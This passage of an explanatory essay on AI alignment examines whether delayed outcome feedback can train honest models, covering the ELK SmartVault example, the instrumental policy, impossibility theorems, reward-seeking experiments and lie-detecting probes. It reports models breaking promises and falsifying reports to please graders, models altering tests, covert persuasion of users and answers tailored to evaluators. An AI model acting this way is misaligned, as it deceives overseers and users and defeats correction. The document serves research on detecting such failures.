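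In practice, overseers can end up relying on hindsight again. Suppose they compare predictions of life in fifty years under several plans. The predicted societies may have technologies and customs that look bizarre today, so the overseers may not be able to tell which one is going well. If they choose the plan under which people seem happiest, they are relying on the judgment of the people who live with the result, and this favors a plan that manipulates those people into happiness.

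The same thing happens if overseers predict what people will write about the future instead of what will happen in it. In the extreme case, a model predicts only the grade that someone in fifty years will give their own society. Today's overseers see just the grade, so they can only agree with it. Plainer facts, such as whether people eat normal food, breathe normal air and come home in the evening, are harder to corrupt this way. But decoupling doesn't protect those facts from tampering, because faked footage fools an outside judge too.

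Christiano and colleagues suggest a further defence against the advertisement. Beforehand, the viewer can't tell which of many advertisements would affect their values, and doesn't much care which one they see. Suppose one advertisement in a thousand would make the viewer a paperclip enthusiast, and after any of the others they would think a life spent making paperclips was a waste. Approval of that life is 100% if only the enthusiast judges it, but 0.1% if all thousand possible versions of the viewer do. Overseers can then reject the outcome without knowing how the advertisement works, or even that it had an effect.

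Only one of the thousand viewers will ever exist, though, so the other 999 verdicts are counterfactual claims that no later observation settles. Christiano and colleagues say it is very unclear whether overseers could get these verdicts from an AI system. They also give a case where averaging would go wrong, in which people slowly lose their reason in most kinds of air and stay sane only in the air they are used to. Averaging over all the kinds of air they might have breathed would make insanity the normal result, and sanity would look like the work of a manipulator. Christiano and colleagues propose giving more weight to conditions like those people are adapted to. They don't want to give special weight to whatever would happen if nobody intervened, since that might include a manipulator too.

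### A chain of future selves

The most developed hopeful answer in the ELK report avoids asking anyone today to judge the distant future. A person judges only the next day, and trust then passes from one day's self to the next:

1. The AI system considers many possible actions and predicts what each would lead to.
2. A person asks it about the possible versions of themselves tomorrow. They might learn that one version missed a meal while another was fed and safe.
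3. They choose the version whose decisions they would most trust. They can also choose someone else, such as a wiser friend.
4. The chosen version judges the following day in the same way, and so on for a long time.
5. The system takes the action that it predicts the last person in the chain would like best.

Each judgement resembles one that people already make when they decide how to spend tomorrow. If the chain goes well, people become wiser along it, and later people can assess things that nobody understands today. The judgements are also decoupled, because each person compares possible futures other than the one they are living in. The AI system mainly has to keep people safe and gather resources they can use once they know what they want. It doesn't need to foresee the last person's opinions in detail.

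Christiano and colleagues say the proposal needs several further assumptions. It must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI system carries out complicated plans on their behalf. People must accept a future in which AI systems look after the basics and otherwise mostly wait for them to decide what is good. The system must be able to reason at a basic level about what people want and what they will say later, and people must be basically reasonable themselves.

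They offer the scheme as an illustration and don't insist that it is desirable. They say it's "not at all clear" that the chain leads somewhere good, because small errors at each step could send it off course. If each day brought a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake that no later self would correct, the chance of going ten years without one would be less than 3%. At one in 100,000, it would be about 96%. Some changes are also too small for anyone to notice from one day to the next, and one could happen on any of the roughly 3,650 days in ten years.

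Christiano and colleagues reply that people without AI run the same risk. Everyone trusts the person they will be tomorrow to look after the day after that, with no guarantee that this ends well. This seems right for ordinary drift, but it is less reassuring if a capable system, or someone using one, is looking for small changes that pass every daily check. They rely on averaging over possible influences to handle that case, which has the difficulties described above. They also need the defending system to reason about the consequences roughly as well as the attacker does.

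The chain doesn't support the argument for waiting, either, because the AI system has to choose an action today, before the later selves exist. It predicts what each of them would say, and it must answer their questions about predicted lives honestly. The proposal therefore assumes a solution to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which the overseers hoped to get from later observation.

### Influence without a paperclip advertisement

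No advertisement today works like the one for paperclips, but a conversation with a chatbot can shift a person's political opinions. Someone who has just had a long argument with a chatbot at least knows it happened and can look for opposing views.

Covert influence would be harder to guard against. Suppose a chatbot argued against a user's view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The user would have no particular reason to look for arguments on the other side.

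Overseers also have to guard against open persuasion. After a project ends, they would naturally ask the model that ran it how it went, and the model can argue that it went well. Overseers can keep their judgement independent of the model's arguments with fairly little effort. They can write down what would count as success before the project starts, and give the results to someone who hasn't discussed them with the model.

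Slow influence would be very hard to measure. Suppose people consulted the same system every day about their work, health and friends, and its developers kept training it on how satisfied those people later said they were. To find out how five years of this had changed them, researchers would need a comparison group who hadn't used such systems for years and didn't get their opinions from people who used them.

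## Whether honesty on checked questions carries over to unchecked ones

A defender of waiting can accept that overseers never get a true and timely observation of many facts, and still rely on premise 4, the claim that a model trained on settled predictions also reports honestly on questions that observation doesn't settle. If premise 4 is true, overseers can ask the model whether a record is false or what a rejected plan would have done.

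The forecasting experiments can't show whether honesty on checked questions carries over to unchecked ones. The trained models did better on new questions, but researchers could score those questions only because their answers also became known.

### Answering for the score

Suppose overseers take the model that predicts Alice's words and also train it to answer questions about her thoughts. They can't check those answers, so they reward ones that sound plausible and fit the model's other answers. In 2020, Christiano pointed out that a model could do well by always working out which answer will get the best score, instead of answering the actual question. He called this the *instrumental policy*. If L(x, y) is the training loss for giving answer y to question x, the policy gives the y that minimizes L(x, y).

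A model asked what Alice will say minimizes its expected loss by giving its real prediction, but if asked whether Alice is happy, it does so by giving whatever answer the overseers will find most believable.

Christiano had two reasons to worry that training would produce this policy. First, it may be simpler than honesty, because a model that already predicts well only has to make the substitution, while an honest model needs an extra mechanism to put its picture of Alice's mind into words. Second, once the model understands its training about as well as a person does, the policy scores at least as well as honesty, because the model can report its real beliefs whenever that scores best. The policy scores better than honesty if the truth sometimes looks slightly wrong to the overseers. A weak model would carry out the policy badly because it would misjudge what earns a good score, so honest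 behaviour in a weak model is poor evidence about a stronger one.

Delayed feedback helps by replacing the overseers' impressions with a recorded outcome. The instrumental policy then gives honest forecasts wherever the record will be accurate and the forecast can't change the outcome. But delayed feedback gives that policy no incentive to answer honestly when nobody will ever score the question.

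### Two reporters that score the same

Christiano and colleagues illustrated the problem with two possible reporters for the SmartVault. The predictor might represent the world as a list of what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The *direct translator* finds the diamond in the predictor's list and works out which of these descriptions fits. The *evaluation simulator* instead works out what the evaluator would conclude from the footage and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

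Suppose the system considers 1,000 plans, and the camera will show a diamond under every one. Inspectors will open the vault a year later. The model's knowledge includes which of three outcomes each plan leads to. In 700 plans the diamond stays, in 200 the inspectors will recognise a fake, and in 100 the fake will fool them too.

| Answer to "Is the diamond there?" | Diamond stays (700) | Inspectors spot the fake (200) | Fake fools the inspectors (100) |
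|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors' record | Yes | No | Yes |
| Direct translator | Yes | No | No |
| Simulator of the inspectors | Yes | No | Yes |
| Simulator of someone watching the camera | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Waiting a year exposes the reporter that simulates someone watching the camera, because it gets 200 plans wrong. But the direct translator and the reporter that simulates the inspectors both get a perfect score on the 900 plans that the inspection settles correctly. They differ only on the other 100, where the overseers most need the truth.

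The overseers also can't set those 100 aside, because their records look just like the records of the 700 good plans. If the overseers train on all 1,000, the simulator of the inspectors is marked right on every answer, and the direct translator loses points on those 100.

Christiano and colleagues tried a series of better evaluators and kept finding this pattern. In one version, a person operates the vault, secretly tampers with the camera, and then labels the footage truthfully. Suppose the person could exploit any of 100 software flaws and picks number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss the attack, so a reporter that simulates this observer will get the label wrong. A reporter that simulates someone checking all 100 flaws will get it right, but would still miss an attack based on physics that people don't understand.

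They then imagined giving people AI assistants to improve their understanding. Even if the assistants were honest, the predictor might learn things in training faster than people could learn them with the assistants' help. Each improvement ruled out a simulator of the worse evaluator but not a simulator of the better one.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Friedl and colleagues turned this informal argument into theorems. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the one the model considers most probable. Their example is a football referee who relies on linesmen to judge offside. If the linesmen are right 99% of the time and the referee passes on one of their mistakes, the referee is honest but not truthful. The same is true of a referee who has perfect linesmen but overrules a correct call in the mistaken belief that someone bribed them.

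By their Theorem 4.1, a model's honest answers are exactly the true ones when it observes enough to determine the answer and is capable enough to draw the right conclusion. Rewarding true answers then also rewards honesty, so waiting helps, because it lets overseers find out which answers were true.

However, the theorem holds only under strict conditions. The model's observations must determine the answer with certainty, which rarely happens in forecasting. The model's answer also must not influence anything else that affects its score, so the theorem doesn't cover a forecast that can cause a bank run.

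Theorem 5.1 concerns training in which evaluators make mistakes that a model can learn to predict. Every model that does as well as possible on such training is dishonest, because it answers with what the evaluator will think. Training on all 1,000 vault plans is an example. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect. Suppose the inspectors miss a certain kind of fake 40% of the time, and the model can't tell when. They still usually conclude that the diamond is gone, so a model that has to give a single answer does best by telling the truth. If they miss it 60% of the time, the model does best by claiming that the diamond is there.

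The theorems cover plain assertions, but overseers who score probabilities have less room for error. At the 40% rate, a model that is certain the diamond is gone minimizes its expected Brier loss by reporting a 40% chance that it is still there.

Theorem 5.2 is the main result, and it applies even when every evaluation during training is correct. Suppose the overseers somehow train only on the 900 plans that the inspectors judge correctly. The argument then runs as follows:

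1. "Say what is true" and "say what the inspectors will record" recommend the same answers on all 900 plans.
2. A model that pursues the inspectors' verdict everywhere therefore does as well in training as an honest one.
3. There are other plans on which the inspectors would be wrong, and there the two goals recommend different answers.
4. If the training method is indifferent between equally capable models, it *may* produce the evaluation simulator.

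The fourth step depends on what indifference means. Friedl and colleagues call a training method indifferent between two models if, for all the developers know, it may produce either of them. It follows quickly from that assumption that the method may produce the dishonest model, but the theorem doesn't establish how likely this is. It might happen almost always or almost never. The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty from feedback on behaviour alone, but not a method that developers have good reason to think favours honest models, or one that uses evidence from inside the model.

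The proofs also simplify the problem by assuming that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables. If a model uses concepts people don't have, it may be hard even to define an honest answer.

The discovery of Neptune shows what later observation contributes. In the formal model, Galle's telescope gives the astronomer an additional input. Before Galle used it, people could have rewarded an AI model only for agreeing with the astronomers' calculations. Afterwards, they could have rewarded it for giving the planet's observed position, one degree away. The observation would have distinguished a model that worked out the true position from one that copied the astronomers, unless the copying model had predicted that someone would look. In that case, it would have given the position the telescope was going to show.

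New instruments are therefore most revealing when they are unexpected. Suppose a laboratory later develops a test that recognises even the best fakes. The inspectors had recorded a diamond for 800 of the 1,000 plans, and 100 of those records are false. If the overseers had carried out all the plans and tested 30 of these supposed diamonds at random, they would have about a 98% chance of finding at least one fake. Finding one would show that a reporter that had called all 800 real couldn't be trusted. But if they retrain the reporter on the laboratory's results, they may get one that simulates the laboratory's test.

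### Which way models lean

It is an empirical question whether real training is indifferent between a model that aims to do what its developers want and one that aims for reward from its grader, the process that scores its outputs. The question is hard to answer because the two models behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

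The researchers wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. In one version, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might recognise that as a test.

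The researchers then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool. The copy could finish the task only by breaking that promise. The researchers used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during a training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Difference |
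|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 9% may not reflect good behaviour, because in that condition the late version believed that its grader wanted honesty and the company's leaders did not. It sided with the grader in both conditions. In one selected transcript, it recalled that the leaders treated any broken promise as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and then made the promise and broke it.

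A second test, in which models could succeed only by falsifying a report, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested whose preferences models followed in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the preference for the grader grew during training, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. Training that directly rewarded cheating also strengthened the preference for the grader. In a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to alter the tests it was supposed to pass, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original.

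Højmark and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning on outcomes is the main cause, because working out what the grader rewards helps with almost any task. If so, this is a serious problem for the hopeful argument, which relies on this kind of training. Still, the growth over time comes from a single training run of one family of models, and the tasks were mostly short programming problems. The trend was weaker and less consistent in two of the four main sets of tasks. The experiments also measured whom a model obeys, which is only indirect evidence of whether it would hide a fact that no grader could check.

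Research on *easy-to-hard generalisation* tests carry-over more directly. Researchers train a model on easy questions and test it on hard ones whose answers they know but withhold from training. Some earlier studies found that training on easy examples worked nearly as well as training on hard ones. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging results in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the answers of thousands of models to rank the questions in six benchmarks by difficulty and divided each benchmark into ten equal groups. They then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one group at a time.

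Training helped most on the groups closest in difficulty to the one a model had trained on. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and some models became less accurate than before training. Training on one group of school-level mathematics problems helped the Qwen models moderately on other groups, but there was almost no carry-over between groups in a set of science questions.

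These experiments measured accuracy, so a model may have failed on hard questions because it didn't know the answers. Difficulty for a model also differs from difficulty for an overseer. Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, had little to do with which questions the models got wrong. An overseer may be unable to check something that is easy for a model, and honesty might carry over better in those cases.

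In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested ways to get true answers without labels for the hard task, which is closer to the problem overseers face. One method used a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They trained it on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one.

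That 0.87 is encouraging for carry-over, since comparing numbers has little to do with computer security. But none of the methods was reliable across all the tests. In one test, the researchers took pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added a note that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Changing the punctuation mostly lowered it by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. A character's opinion thus reduced accuracy much more than irrelevant changes of style did, which is what overseers would fear from an evaluation simulator.

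The methods also produced confident results for political claims that have no factual answer. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because overseers would have no correct answers to check the results against.

### Making honesty the easier solution

If two reporters score equally well, training might still favour the honest one. Christiano and colleagues looked for such a bias and at first found the idea promising. A penalty on complexity might favour a direct translator, because it needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and human ones, whereas an evaluation simulator needs a complete model of how people reason.

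The dictionary that translates the predictor's concepts into human ones can grow without any obvious limit. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, getting from those to "a diamond on a pedestal" takes a long chain of definitions. Simulating people gets no harder as the predictor becomes more complicated, so for a sufficiently complicated predictor the simulator is the simpler solution.

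Penalising computation works somewhat better, because the translator can reuse the predictor's computation of where the diamond is, while the simulator has to work out the evaluator's conclusions separately. Christiano and colleagues couldn't rule out that some clever set of training questions would make the translator reliably need less computation than the simulator. At the time, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that there is a method that works whatever form a model's internal reasoning takes.

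The Alignment Research Center invited others to propose solutions, and its *ELK prize results* report that it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. One popular idea was to reward a reporter whose answers help a second AI model with a task, on the grounds that true answers are useful. But a dishonest reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words. Even if overseers removed its choice of wording, it could encode the information in its answers to questions they can't check.

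There is also some experimental evidence about which training makes honesty spread. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) describes a method for teaching language models to report their hidden objectives by training them to say in a follow-up whether their previous answer was true. One test used difficult questions that a model got wrong ten times out of ten, usually with the same false answer. When the researchers trained the model to give follow-ups that matched the facts but contradicted its beliefs, most of the carry-over to other kinds of honesty disappeared. When the follow-ups matched the model's mistaken beliefs, much of it came back.

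This suggests that honesty spreads when a model practises saying what it believes. Overseers who wait learn the facts, which can differ from what the model believed. If they use outcomes to label yes-or-no answers, they may train the model to say things it considers false. A proper scoring rule reduces this problem in forecasting, because it rewards the model for reporting its belief.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a different remedy. Developers tell the model during training how good the oversight is, vary that quality, and later ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would accept. In the SmartVault, a model could learn how the accepted answer changes between someone watching the camera and inspectors a year later, then extend that pattern to an ideal evaluator. This makes the model's skill at simulating evaluators useful to overseers. But developers have no examples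 of an ideal evaluator's judgments on questions that no real evaluator can check, so the last step still depends on what the model learned from checked answers carrying over to unchecked ones.

### Checking answers against each other

Overseers can check whether many answers are consistent with each other even when they can't check any one answer on its own. Suppose two almost identical plans both involve tampering, but people can see it in only one. A reporter that describes tampering in the plan where it is visible and denies it in the other is probably simulating an evaluator.

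One of the prizewinning proposals extends this idea. A robber puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The robber takes one second to put up the screen on the first attempt, half a second on the second, a quarter on the third, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames and leaves no trace on film. Almost nothing about the robbery has changed between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so the direct translator gives nearly the same answers, but the evaluation simulator switches to reporting that the diamond is safe. Overseers could penalise such abrupt changes in answers.

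To do this automatically, they have to know when two situations are nearly the same. The Alignment Research Center points out that comparing the predictor's internal states, the obvious way to tell, can fail. If the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences, inserting the word "not" changes its internal state only slightly but reverses the meaning.

A dishonest reporter can also learn to pass consistency checks. Christiano and colleagues suspect that a consistent false story is always available, since otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. In the SmartVault, a reporter could maintain that the diamond is safe and adjust its answers about the robber and the camera to match. Keeping such a story consistent over thousands of unexpected questions might take so much computation that honesty becomes the easier solution. Christiano and colleagues call their case against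 consistency checks "very far from watertight", and it seems reasonable to use the checks as one safeguard among several. Using delayed outcomes as well makes a false story harder to maintain, because it must also fit every fact that eventually comes out.

### Looking inside the model

The two reporters give the same answers on the 900 plans but calculate them differently. The most direct way to tell them apart is to look at the calculations.

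Researchers can already detect some of what a model leaves unsaid. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about its grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which is good evidence that the model was using it. Højmark and colleagues point out that even the reasoning a model writes down often doesn't match what it then does, so overseers need this kind of internal evidence.

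A lie detector would be even more useful. *Did you lie?* (2026) tests a probe that reads a model's internal activity while the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The probe's median balanced accuracy across models was 0.82 on a varied set of deceptive answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that the probe classifies correctly, so guessing would score 0.5. Asking whether the answer was honest or truthful worked slightly less well, at 0.79.

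A score of 0.82 could mean, for example, that the probe catches 70% of lies and clears 94% of honest answers. Suppose overseers used such a probe on the 800 plans for which the simulator of the inspectors reports a diamond. It would flag 70 of the 100 false reports and 42 of the 700 true ones. The overseers could then investigate 112 plans instead of 800, but they would still miss 30 plans with a perfect fake.

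The probe might do worse than this on an evaluation simulator. A model that has learned to treat "Is the diamond there?" as a question about the inspectors' record may not represent its answer as a lie. Researchers also need examples of lies to build and test a detector, and can only use lies they already know about. Training the model until the probe stops flagging its answers could make the probe less reliable, just as training on written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative.

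In 2020, Flint drew a more radical conclusion from Christiano's problem, taking it as a general argument against relying on searches for models whose outputs score well. Developers usually run such searches over a huge number of possible models, but the searches can't distinguish between models that produce the same outputs. Flint argued that people need to understand how their AI systems work. In Flint's astronomy example, a civilisation that had worked out Newton's laws for itself wouldn't have to judge a model's explanations by how plausible they sounded.

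The diagnosis is convincing, since a better simulator could still pass each improved test of outputs. It's much less clear that people can achieve the understanding Flint asks for. Christiano and colleagues expect that capable models may reason partly in ways that have no short explanation, and a developer who waited for a complete explanation could fall behind competitors who didn't. But overseers may not need a complete explanation. To choose between the two reporters, they only need to find out whether the answer about the diamond comes from the part of the model that tracks the diamond or the part that predicts what the inspectors will write down.
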